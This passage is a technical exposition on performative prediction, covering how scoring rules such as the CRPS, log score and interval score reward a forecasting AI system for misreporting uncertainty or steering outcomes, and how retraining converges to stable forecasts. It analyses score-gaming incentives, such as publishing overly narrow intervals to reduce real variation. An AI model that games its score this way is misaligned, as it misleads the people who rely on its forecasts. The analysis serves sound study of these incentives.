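Miller and colleagues give an example that fits the formula exactly. A forecaster publishes a single number θ, the outcome follows N(μ, ε²θ²), and the loss is the squared error. The stable forecast is μ, but the optimal one is μ/(1 + ε²). The forecast does not affect the mean, so b = 0, and the optimal forecast's error is ε²θ.

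The sign of the error depends on how people react. Suppose a health agency forecasts hospital admissions, and a higher forecast makes people more careful. If the agency forecasts a mean of m, admissions average 150 − 0.5m a day, with a standard deviation of a tenth of their mean. A higher forecast lowers the spread, so the agency scores better by forecasting too high. The error is small, as the best report under the log score is 100.2 and the true mean is then 99.9. When a higher forecast lowers the outcome, b is negative, which makes the denominator larger and the error smaller.

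When the forecaster's influence is strong, the three scores no longer have the same best report. In the inflation example where a published mean of m leads to N(1 + m/2, (m/2)²), the best report is about N(1.05, 0.73²) under the CRPS and N(1, 0.71²) under the log score. Under the 90% interval score, the loss keeps falling as the published mean approaches zero. In the limit, the office publishes an interval from −1% to 1%, and inflation comes out at almost exactly 1%, the upper end of the interval.

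The interval score permits this because widening the interval to cover an error in the mean adds little to the loss. Lowering the published mean by one point widens the gap between the published and true means by half a point. Extending the interval at both ends to cover that gap adds one point to the loss. Lowering the published mean also reduces the standard deviation by half a point, which reduces the loss by between 1.75 and 2.06 points.

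### When the published spread changes the true spread

A published range can also affect the outcome. If the office publishes a wide range for house prices, buyers and sellers may disagree more about what a house is worth, and prices may vary more as a result. Suppose the published mean is correct and the true standard deviation is σ = 9 + 0.1s, where s is the published standard deviation. If the office publishes s = 10, the true standard deviation is also 10. A second market has the same fixed point but responds more strongly, with σ = 5 + 0.5s.

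Write c for the slope, which is 0.1 in the first market and 0.5 in the second. Differentiating the expected losses gives a condition for the best report under each score:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Log score:}\quad & s^2 + c\,\sigma s - \sigma^2 = 0,\\
\text{CRPS:}\quad & 2(s + c\,\sigma)^2 = s^2 + \sigma^2,\\
\text{Interval score:}\quad & 1-\Phi(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{c\,\varphi(x)}{z}, \qquad x = \frac{zs}{\sigma}.
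\end{aligned}$$

The next table gives the solutions. The coverage column shows how often the index falls inside the forecast's nominal 90% interval.

| True spread | Score | Published spread | Spread that follows | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 9 + 0.1s | Log score | 9.46 | 9.95 | 88% |
| σ = 9 + 0.1s | CRPS | 7.93 | 9.79 | 82% |
| σ = 9 + 0.1s | Interval score, 90% | 9.57 | 9.96 | 89% |
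| σ = 5 + 0.5s | Log score | 6.40 | 8.20 | 80% |
| σ = 5 + 0.5s | CRPS | 1.27 | 5.63 | 29% |
| σ = 5 + 0.5s | Interval score, 90% | 6.14 | 8.07 | 79% |

Every score rewards a range that is too narrow, but the CRPS rewards a much larger misreport than the log score or the interval score. In the second market, house prices become steadier, with a standard deviation of 5.6 instead of 10. But a bank that set aside reserves to cover the published 90% interval would find prices outside it 71% of the time.

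If a wide range makes people cautious and this reduces the true spread, the forecaster exaggerates its uncertainty instead. With σ = 11 − 0.1s, the best reported spread s is 10.5 under the log score, 11.9 under the CRPS and 10.3 under the 90% interval score.

For small c, the three conditions reduce to

$$s \approx \sigma\,(1 - kc),$$

with k equal to 1/2 for the log score, 2 for the CRPS and 1/z² for the interval score. The factor k is the reward for a small reduction in the true spread, divided by the steepness of the penalty for misreporting it. Since 1/z² is 0.37 for a 90% interval, weak influence distorts the reported spread least under the interval score and more than five times as much under the CRPS.

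The ranking of the top rules changes as the forecaster's influence grows. In the second market, the log score already produces a report slightly closer to the truth than the interval score does. With a slope near 1, the nominal 90% interval covers about 69% of outcomes under the log score and 52% under the interval score.

Once the slope reaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, the best report under the CRPS has no spread. The office would publish a single figure as if it were certain, even though prices still varied. This can't happen under the log score while any variation remains, because the loss would be infinite.

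The forecaster's gains are small when influence is weak. In the first market, misreporting lowers the expected CRPS by 1.1%, the interval score by 0.2% and the log score by 0.003. In the second, the reductions are 31%, 12% and 0.13. A forecaster learning from noisy scores might not detect the gains in the first market.

The best reports are also not hard to find for a system that accounts for its influence. Miller and colleagues prove that in location-scale families the expected loss can be convex, or bowl-shaped, however strong the influence. Their theorem needs assumptions about the loss that these scores don't all satisfy, but a direct check shows that the expected CRPS and interval score are convex in m and s for the linear responses used here. Adjusting m and s step by step to lower the expected score therefore leads to the misreport from any starting point.

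### Why the CRPS tolerates narrow forecasts

The CRPS is an average of scores for individual quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with a given probability. For the quantile $q$ at probability $\tau$, Bracher and colleagues define the score as

$$\mathrm{QS}_\tau(q,y) = 2\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau\big)(q-y).$$

Averaging the quantile score over all τ between 0 and 1 gives the CRPS. An interval score uses only the two quantiles at the interval's endpoints. It is the sum of their quantile scores, divided by α.

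If a normal forecast reports too narrow a spread, its 95% quantile moves a long way, its 60% quantile moves a little and its median stays where it is. But the loss at the median still falls when the outcome becomes less variable. Losses at the central quantiles therefore reward the forecaster for reducing the true spread but do little to penalise misreporting it.

For a quantile that lies z standard deviations from the mean, the reward is proportional to φ(z) and the steepness of the penalty is proportional to z²φ(z). Averaging both over all the quantiles gives

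$$k = \frac{\int \varphi(z)^2\,dz}{\int z^2\varphi(z)^2\,dz} = 2.$$

The quantiles between 25% and 75% supply 66% of the reward and only 18% of the penalty.

Suppose a forecaster understates the spread by 20%. This worsens the CRPS by as much as a 1.1% increase in the true spread would. The equivalent increase is 6.0% for the log score and 6.5% for the 90% interval score. A forecaster scored by the CRPS therefore gains from the understatement if it reduces the true spread by only a little over 1%.

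The weighted interval score inherits most of this weakness. It combines the error of the median with K interval scores at different levels:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left[\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right],$$

where m is the median. The weights α/2 cancel the division by α in each interval score, so every quantile counts equally. With many evenly spaced levels, the result approaches the CRPS.

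*EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater data, describes the weighted interval score as the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology. It uses 11 intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) also uses 11, ranging from 10% to 98%. These levels cover slightly more of the tails than evenly spaced levels would. For a normal forecast, they give a k of about 1.69, which is closer to the CRPS's value than to the log score's.

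| Score | Factor k |
|---|---|
| Interval score, 95% | 0.26 |
| Interval score, 90% | 0.37 |
| Log score | 0.50 |
| Interval score, 80% | 0.61 |
| Weighted interval score, 11 intervals | 1.69 |
| CRPS | 2.00 |
| Interval score, 50% | 2.20 |

Outcomes rarely fall outside a 99% interval, so an office that makes one forecast a year would need decades of data to see whether its intervals were too narrow. This weighs against very wide intervals, despite the advantage of their low factor in the table (0.15 for a 99% interval).

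Forecasts that do not affect their outcomes show a similar difference between the scores. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 influenza models from the 2016/2017 season. Two models with fairly accurate centres but overly narrow distributions did comparatively well on the CRPS and the weighted interval score, but exceptionally badly on the log score. The team's two forecasts for a count of 190 fit the same pattern. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) later revised the weighted interval scores in *Correction* to 88.9 for the narrower forecast and 105.3 for the wider one, but the ranking did not change.

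Gneiting and Raftery found a similar pattern in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The weather models' own spread was too narrow, and the constant multiplier that gave the best score was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. Wessel and colleagues note that fitting a model with the CRPS tends to produce narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood does. Part of the difference in these cases comes from large misses, to which the log score is especially sensitive. The derivation above assumes that the normal shape is correct, so these cases only partly support the explanation.

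### Unbounded and capped rewards

The ranking changes when a forecaster can make the outcome almost certain. Suppose the true spread always equals the published one. The entropy of the log score, log σ + 1.419, then has no lower limit as the standard deviation σ approaches zero. Halving σ always improves the expected score by 0.693, whether σ falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.010 to 0.005.

Under the CRPS, the first of these halvings earns 2.82 and the second earns 0.0028. Starting from σ = 10, the most a forecaster can gain is 5.64 under the CRPS and 41.3 under the 90% interval score. A forecaster graded on either score soon has little left to gain from further control over the outcome, whereas under the log score every halving earns the same amount.

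The log score has a related weakness when an outcome can take an exact value with positive probability. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the log score encouraged artificially high densities on the values that could occur. An influential forecaster could create such a value. If it arranged even a 1% chance that the index would land on exactly 100, perhaps through a price guarantee, it could put 1% of its probability into a spike at that point. Its expected loss would fall without limit as the spike narrowed.

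The office can prevent this by grading the probability of each rounded value instead of the density. If it publishes the index to one decimal place, the log score becomes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rounded outcome, which can't fall below zero. The total gain from narrowing the forecast, starting at σ = 10, is then about 6.02. Each halving of σ still improves the score by about 0.69 until σ becomes comparable to the rounding interval.

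### Which quantities attract influence

Gains under the CRPS and the interval score are measured in the units of the outcome. For a single quantity, changing the units multiplies the reward and the penalty by the same number, so the best report stays the same. The units matter when one AI system forecasts many quantities and receives the total or average score.

Suppose the system forecasts the house-price index, with a standard deviation of 10, and inflation, with a standard deviation of 1. Halving the standard deviation improves the CRPS by 2.82 for the index and 0.28 for inflation, but improves the log score by 0.69 for either. If the system can influence either but not both, it has more to gain under the CRPS from influencing the index, because the index is measured in larger numbers. If the system also forecast house sales, counting them singly instead of in thousands would multiply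 the CRPS reward for influencing them by 1,000.

The uneven weighting also matters for forecasters without influence. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider small errors proportional to the true spread, σ. The expected loss from such an error grows with σ under the CRPS but not under the log score. Average CRPS values therefore depend mostly on the least predictable quantities. Bracher and colleagues defend this property for epidemics, arguing that an error of 200 deaths matters more than an error of two. The weighting also determines where an influential forecaster has most to gain from using its influence.

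Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that removes the dependence on units by dividing by the forecast's own expected CRPS and adding a logarithmic term. Written as a loss, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y) = \frac12\left[1 + \frac{\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)}{H(F)} + \log\big(2H(F)\big)\right],$$

where H(F) is the CRPS entropy of the forecast. For normal outcomes, the same calculation as before gives k = 2/3, a third of the CRPS's factor. In the market where σ = 9 + 0.1s, the best report improves from 7.93 to 9.29. But the entropy is now half the logarithm of σ plus a constant, so the reward for driving the spread towards zero is unbounded again.

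Their robust CRPS limits the reward instead. It measures distances as the ordinary CRPS does, but counts any distance above a chosen limit as that limit. Its entropy can't exceed half the limit, so neither can the forecaster's gain over an accurate report. The cap is the same for every quantity, although gains below it still depend on the units.

### Outcomes that are not normal

The result that moving the mean does not improve the expected score depends on the spread staying the same. With skewed outcomes, the spread often grows with the level. Suppose that the logarithm of the house-price index is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a published median of m leads to a true median of 10√m. The fixed point is again 100. Under the log score, the best published median is 98.0, which leads to a true median of 99.0. Understating helps because the relative spread is constant, so a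 lower index varies by fewer points. The CRPS and the interval score reward a similar understatement.

Miller and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the outcome is exponentially distributed with a mean proportional to the forecast. Every forecast is stable, but zero is optimal under squared error because the outcome then has no spread.

One response is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for epidemics, alongside the usual scores. It shows that if the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, the expected CRPS of an accurate forecast on the log scale is roughly the same at every level. This removes the reward for lowering the level in the skewed example.

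Scoring on the log scale, however, creates a new incentive when the spread is fixed in points. In the example where the index follows N(50 + 0.5m, 10²), a spread of 10 points is relatively smaller at a higher price level, so the best report rises from 100 to about 102, with a true mean of about 101.

Taking logarithms of the outcome subtracts log y from the log score's loss. Bosse and colleagues note that differences between competing forecasts' log scores do not depend on the scale, which holds when the forecasts face the same outcome. But a forecaster who can raise y gains from the extra term. In the same example, the log score's best report also moves to about 102.

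Bounded outcomes, such as percentages, usually vary less near the ends of their range. Suppose an accurate forecast would be that about 20% of houses sell below the asking price. Suppose also that the true share moves half as far as the forecast, and that its standard deviation is √(μ(1−μ))/10, which is four percentage points at 20%. The formula for the error in the mean then gives a forecast of about 19.4% and a true share of about 19.7%. If the accurate forecast were 80%, the forecaster would push it upwards instead.

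When the outcome distribution has two peaks, the forecaster may be able to decide which peak the outcome falls near. Suppose that an index will end near either 80 or 120, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 5 around each. If a forecast could make one peak certain, the entropy of the log score would fall by log 2, or 0.69, however far apart the peaks were. The CRPS entropy would fall from 11.4 to 2.8, and by more if the peaks were further apart, so the CRPS gives the forecaster the most reason to intervene when the two possible outcomes differ most.

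The shape of the forecast matters for the interval score too. A 90% interval fully determines a normal forecast, but not a more flexible one. If the office publishes a whole distribution but is scored only on the interval, its AI system can move the median within the interval without directly affecting its score. If buyers react to the median, the system can use it to steer prices.

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) provide software with exact CRPS formulas for many other distributions, so the same calculations are possible there. The factors 1/2, 2 and 1/z² hold only for normal forecasts, but the CRPS gives weight to the central quantiles whatever the shape of the distribution.

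## Whether an accurate forecast exists, and whether retraining reaches it

Each example so far had at least one accurate forecast, and the question was whether the scores would reward it. Some response maps have no accurate forecast. Where one exists, the statistics office still has to find it, usually by retraining the AI system on the latest outcomes and publishing again.

### Conditions for an accurate forecast

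In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, responded mathematically to Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasting. They argued that a forecaster can in principle publish a figure that comes true after people have reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the argument requires only that the outcome lie in a bounded range and depend continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

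Suppose a newspaper privately expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote. Some voters swing to the underdog, so every point above 50% in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by 0.4 points. If the newspaper published 52%, the candidate would get 51.2%. The accurate forecast is 51.4%, because the candidate would then get 51.4%. With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the accurate forecast would be 53.3%.

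On a graph with the published share on the horizontal axis and the resulting share on the vertical axis, a forecast is accurate wherever the curve meets the diagonal. At a forecast of 0%, the result cannot be below 0%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At a forecast of 100%, the result cannot be above 100%, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one accurate forecast exists.

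Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several numbers, such as a mean and a standard deviation. Schauder's version extends it to whole distributions on a bounded range, provided that small changes in the forecast, as measured by the CRPS divergence, cause only small changes in the outcome distribution. The accurate forecast may be one of certainty. For example, if house prices always vary half as much as the office forecasts, the only accurate standard deviation is zero.

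Without a bounded range there may be no fixed point. If unions always push inflation one point above the published mean, no published mean is accurate.

A jump in the response can also rule out an accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a forecaster publishes the probability of a large wave of infections. If the figure is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and the wave does not happen, so the forecast is too high. If it is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the wave is certain to happen, so the forecast is too low.

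An accurate forecast becomes possible again if the forecaster gives one forecast with social distancing and another without it. Bracher and co-authors took a simpler precaution in 2021 by forecasting Covid-19 only over periods too short for new health measures to have much effect.

Real governments rarely react at one exact figure. Suppose instead that the chance of distancing rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. The response is now continuous, and 50% is an accurate forecast. But the response is so steep that the forecaster would have to hit 50% almost exactly. Each extra point in the forecast lowers the chance of a wave by ten points, so if the forecaster published 51%, the true probability would be 40%.

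### Calibration without a fixed point

When no single forecast is accurate, a forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. If the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%, the event happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one. The average is 50.05%, which equals the average forecast.

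The forecasts are calibrated only under checks that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. Events with a forecast of about 50% happen about half the time, but anyone who separated the 50% forecasts from the 50.1% forecasts would find both off by a point. The errors are much larger in the Covid-19 example, where a forecast of 50% always precedes a wave and a forecast of 50.1% never does. A forecaster who alternates between them at random is still calibrated under a check that treats the two alike.

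Perdomo proves that forecasters can reach this kind of calibration for any response map, even one that has jumps and is unknown to them. The outcome must be bounded. It may depend on the published forecast and on known features of the case, such as a patient's age, but the forecast must not change those features.

An algorithm called K29 achieves this. For each figure it could publish, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from similar cases with forecasts close to that figure. If the total is positive for some figures and negative for others, it publishes a figure for which the total is zero. If the total at 100% is positive or zero, it publishes 100%, and if the total at 0% is negative or zero, it publishes 0%. With any of these choices, the next outcome cannot add to the existing bias, so the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one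 over the square root of the number of forecasts. After training, the forecaster picks one of the rules from past rounds at random for each new case.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. With ten checks and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound on the average error is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts and about 1.2 points after a million. The actual error may be smaller, but the method suits forecasts about individual patients or students better than forecasts of annual inflation. For continuous outcomes, the theorem covers only the forecast mean.

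When forecasts are calibrated, users can rely on them on average, so a hospital that receives a thousand forecasts of about 30% can plan for about 300 cases. For yes/no outcomes, a forecaster who passes suitable calibration checks is also performatively stable under squared error, which means that no forecasting rule in the comparison group would have had a lower squared error on the outcomes that occurred.

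But calibrated forecasts may be almost uninformative. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce there. Always publishing 0% or always publishing 100% would reduce this to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. Whether steering is an improvement depends on the event. If the event is an epidemic, a forecast of 0% makes it very unlikely and a forecast of 100% makes it almost certain, but both receive the same score.

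### Retraining round by round

Most AI forecasters publish a single forecast instead of drawing one at random. In each round of retraining, engineers fit the model to the outcomes that followed its last forecast, publish the new forecast and collect the outcomes that follow. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version, with unlimited data in every round, repeated risk minimization.

Under any strictly proper score, each round replaces the forecast $F$ with $R(F)$, as long as the model can represent that distribution. In the house-price market where the true standard deviation is $5 + 0.5s$, a forecaster that exploits its influence publishes a standard deviation of 1.27 under the CRPS and 6.40 under the log score. Retraining leads from either figure to the accurate value of 10. Starting from 1.27, the published values are 5.6, 7.8, 8.9 and so on. Each round treats the latest outcomes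 as given, so the fit has no incentive to influence them. (Some ways of training an AI system do create this incentive.)

The table below follows the published mean of the house-price index under four responses, all with a fixed point at 100.

| Round | 50 + 0.5m | 150 − 0.5m | 220 − 1.2m | −20 + 1.2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 112 | 88 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
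| 3 | 95 | 105 | 117.3 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 101.3 | 124.9 | 75.1 |

Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from the accurate value, 100, by the slope. With a slope of 0.5, the forecast closes half the gap each round. With −0.5, it overshoots 100, but by less each time. With −1.2, it overshoots by more each time because buyers overreact to each correction. With 1.2, it moves further from 100 each round.

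The choice of score matters again if the model cannot represent the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the index equals $50 + 0.5m$ plus a skewed error, an exponential variable shifted to have mean zero and standard deviation 10, but the office's model can produce only normal distributions. Retraining then settles on a different forecast under each score.

| Score | Stable forecast | True mean that follows |
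|---|---|---|
| Log score | N(100, 10²) | 100 |
| CRPS | N(96.9, 7.9²) | 98.5 |
| Interval score, 90% | N(110.5, 9.0²) | 105.2 |

Training on the log score matches the forecast to the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes. Training on the interval score matches it to the 5% and 95% quantiles, whose midpoint lies above the mean because the outcomes have a long upper tail. Buyers react to the published mean, so this mismatch raises house prices by about five points. The forecaster does not exploit its influence in any of these cases. The error comes from fitting a distribution of the wrong shape, and the market's response doubles it.

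### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of the slope condition for models with any number of parameters, written together as $\theta$. Their theorem uses a measure of influence and two properties of the loss.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures the model's influence on the outcome. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, the outcome distributions they lead to differ by at most $\varepsilon d$ in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When the forecast only shifts the mean, $\varepsilon$ is the absolute value of the slope.

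The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much an outcome can affect the fit. If the outcome changes by one unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most $\beta$.

Strong convexity with constant $\gamma$ means that, for every outcome, the loss must curve upwards in the parameters at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and retraining converges to it from any starting point $\theta_0$. After $k$ rounds,

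$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart. Their outcome distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients used in retraining differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, this can move the best fit by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. If $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma < 1$, each round therefore brings the two models closer by at least a fixed factor. If one of them is already stable, retraining leaves it unchanged and the other approaches it.

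For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition requires a slope between −1 and 1, as in the table. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any assumption does not hold. Convexity without a minimum curvature is not enough, because the shift in the data can then undo the gain from the latest fit.

The theorem does not directly cover the CRPS or the interval score. Both losses grow almost linearly for large errors, so their curvature has no positive lower bound. The gradient of the interval score also jumps when the outcome crosses an endpoint. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point out that only the expected loss needs to be strongly convex, which helps with the CRPS. Even then, the condition can be stricter than necessary. If the forecast and the outcomes are both normal with a standard deviation of 10, the condition allows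 slopes of at most about 0.7 under the CRPS, although retraining converges for any slope between −1 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart stable and optimal models can be. Suppose that a one-unit change in the outcome changes the loss by at most $L$, and that the optimal model is a distance $d$ from the stable one. On the outcomes that the stable model brings about, the optimal model's expected loss is higher by at least $\gamma d^2/2$. Its effect on the outcomes can recover at most $L\varepsilon d$. The optimal model cannot be worse overall, so

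$$d \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

In the coin example, the stable forecast was 72.2% and the optimal one was 75%. At the optimal forecast, the loss differs by 0.5 between heads and tails, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 2. The bound is therefore 5 percentage points, and the actual gap between the two forecasts is 2.8.

When the forecaster's influence is strong, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the house-price market above, the stable and optimal standard deviations under the CRPS differ by 8.7, but the same calculation gives a bound of about 28.

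### Retraining under strong influence

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model can be intractable for any method, not only retraining, once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above the theorem's limit of 1. The problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm for either. The result holds even with squared error and outcomes that respond linearly to the model.

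Finding an accurate forecast can be hard when there are many parameters, each confined to a range, but it is much easier for a single published figure. If the response is continuous, the office can publish a figure in the middle of the range, see whether outcomes are higher or lower than that figure, and repeat with the half of the range that contains a fixed point. However, it has to publish several inaccurate forecasts along the way.

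A less drastic remedy is pooling, which fits the model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones. Under the response $220 - 1.2m$, ordinary retraining diverges, but with pooling the older data damp the swings, and the published means are 90, 112, 98.8, 99.7 and 99.9. When feedback is positive with a slope above 1, the forecast still drifts away from 100, but more slowly. Pooling also slows retraining that would have converged anyway. Under $50 + 0.5m$, starting from 60, the forecast reaches 90.2 after five rounds with pooling and 98.8 without it.

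Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, generalise this remedy to "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, however the data arise. Examples are refitting to all past data, if the loss is strongly convex, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes. After $T$ rounds, the engineers pick one of the $T$ models at random each time they need a forecast. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the outcomes the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

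In the Covid-19 threshold example, ordinary retraining that starts from a forecast of 0% alternates between 0% and 100% forever, while refitting to all past outcomes gives 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, settling around 50%. Such thresholds are common where officials act on a cutoff. For example, Farina and Perdomo mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level.

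The mixture's remaining instability shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$ for strongly convex losses and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for convex ones. The convex case can cover all three scores. The log score and the CRPS are convex if the system forecasts by weighting a fixed set of distributions, and the interval score is convex in the two endpoints. The result assumes bounded gradients, so for the log score the forecast density must also never get close to zero.

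Stability is a weaker property for a mixture of models than for a single model. In the Covid-19 example, the mixture scores no worse than any fixed forecast, but a reader who noticed that a wave follows every forecast of exactly 50% could predict much better. The theorem also doesn't provide a single forecast that the office could still endorse after publishing it.

### Stable signals and outside changes

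What does retraining learn when much of the data reflects the model's own influence? Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, so people watch them more. Let $q$ be a video's quality and $f$ the platform's prediction, both measured relative to the average video, and suppose that average watch time is $aq + bf$. With squared error, each round of retraining gives

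$$f_{\text{new}} = aq + bf_{\text{old}}.$$

If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, nine-tenths of the weight falls on the platform's own prediction. Retraining still converges to $f = q$, because each round moves the prediction toward $q$ and the effect of the starting prediction fades. It takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

With stronger feedback, the accurate prediction can rate the best videos lowest. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the only fixed point is $f = -q$. These predictions come true because people watch what the platform promotes. Ordinary retraining moves away from this point, but the predictions grow without limit.

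Hardt controls the growth with regularisation, a penalty of $\delta f^2$ for predictions far from zero. Retraining then converges to $aq/(1+\delta-b)$ whenever $b$ lies between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With $\delta = 4$ in the example, the platform predicts $q/3$, which ranks the videos correctly, but the average watch time is $5q/3$, five times the prediction. That error may be acceptable to a platform that needs only a ranking, but not to a statistics office that publishes inflation forecasts.

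In linear cases like these, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the fixed point. Under $220 - 1.2m$ the published means were 90, 112 and 85.6. The second change was −1.2 times the first, so the slope is −1.2. The fixed point is then $(112 + 1.2 \times 90)/2.2 = 100$, even though retraining diverges. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds. The office also needs enough outcomes in each round to measure the mean precisely, which one inflation figure a year would not provide.

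The principle also applies to forecasts of whole distributions, such as a language model's forecast of the next word, which engineers train with the log score. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the text for each new round comes from the previous model and the rest is real. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from the distribution of real text by $\lambda$. With any constant share of real text, the model eventually converges to that distribution, but if the share is only 10%, it again takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the error. If all the text comes from the model, every forecast is a fixed point and the model stays where it started. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, repeated training on generated text can degrade a model.

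Outcomes that the forecast cannot affect help retraining in a similar way. In the model of Lee and Zrnic, a share $w$ of the data comes from an outside source and the rest responds to the forecast. This relaxes the convergence condition to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-w)\beta}.$$

Suppose a quarter of house buyers ignore the forecast and pay 100 on average, while the rest respond with a slope of −1.2. The overall slope is then −0.9, so retraining converges, but slowly.

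A change in what the other buyers pay can also move the fixed point. If the responsive buyers have a slope of 1.2 instead, the overall slope is 0.9, and the fixed point is still 100. But if the other buyers start paying 110, the fixed point rises to 125, because the responsive buyers amplify the change. Retraining then has to reach a fixed point that has moved much further than the other buyers' price did.

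Lee and Zrnic simulated both effects with credit data on 30,000 people. In the simulation, some applicants adjusted their details to improve their predicted score and others did not. When the characteristics of those who did not adjust stayed constant, retraining tracked the stable model better if that group remained large. When those characteristics changed at random every round, retraining did better if the group shrank quickly. The applicants' responses came from a formula, so the experiment illustrates the theory but does not measure how real borrowers behave.

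### Which fixed point retraining reaches

The convergence theorem guarantees a single stable model only when influence is weak. When there are several stable models, where retraining ends depends on where it starts. The bank-run example had accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the slopes of the response map are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. If the newspaper's AI starts at 55%, ten rounds of retraining lower its forecast to about 22%, and it continues towards 10%. If it starts at 65%, ten rounds raise its forecast to about 83%, and it continues towards 90%. The 60% forecast is performatively stable by definition, but because the slope there is above 1, retraining moves away from it after the slightest error.

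A small difference in the first forecast can therefore decide whether the bank probably survives. Retraining neither favours nor avoids the run, whereas a forecaster that optimises its Brier or log score would choose a forecast near 100% wherever it started.

Once the forecast has settled at 90%, runs happen 90% of the time, and refitting the model returns the same forecast. Further data will not show that a lower forecast could lead to fewer runs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. If the newspaper published 50% instead, the true probability would be 47.6%, and later rounds of retraining would bring the forecast down to 10%.

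## Prediction intervals when the world reacts

A statistics office that publishes only a range needs that range to contain the outcome at the advertised rate, say nine times in ten, but does not need an accurate distribution. Conformal prediction is a popular way to achieve this because it works with any forecasting model and sets the width of the range from the model's past errors. Its standard guarantee assumes that publishing the range does not change the outcomes.

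### How past errors set the width

Suppose the office has 99 past forecasts of the house-price index, for years not used to fit the model. It sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 16 points, the office publishes its next forecast plus or minus 16.

The next forecast will bring the number of errors to 100. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the outcome falls inside the interval. With $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the office takes the error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

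Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this works for any model. A poor model has large past errors, so it gets wide intervals that still cover the outcome 90% of the time on average. Coverage may be higher in quiet years and lower in turbulent ones.

### When people react to the interval

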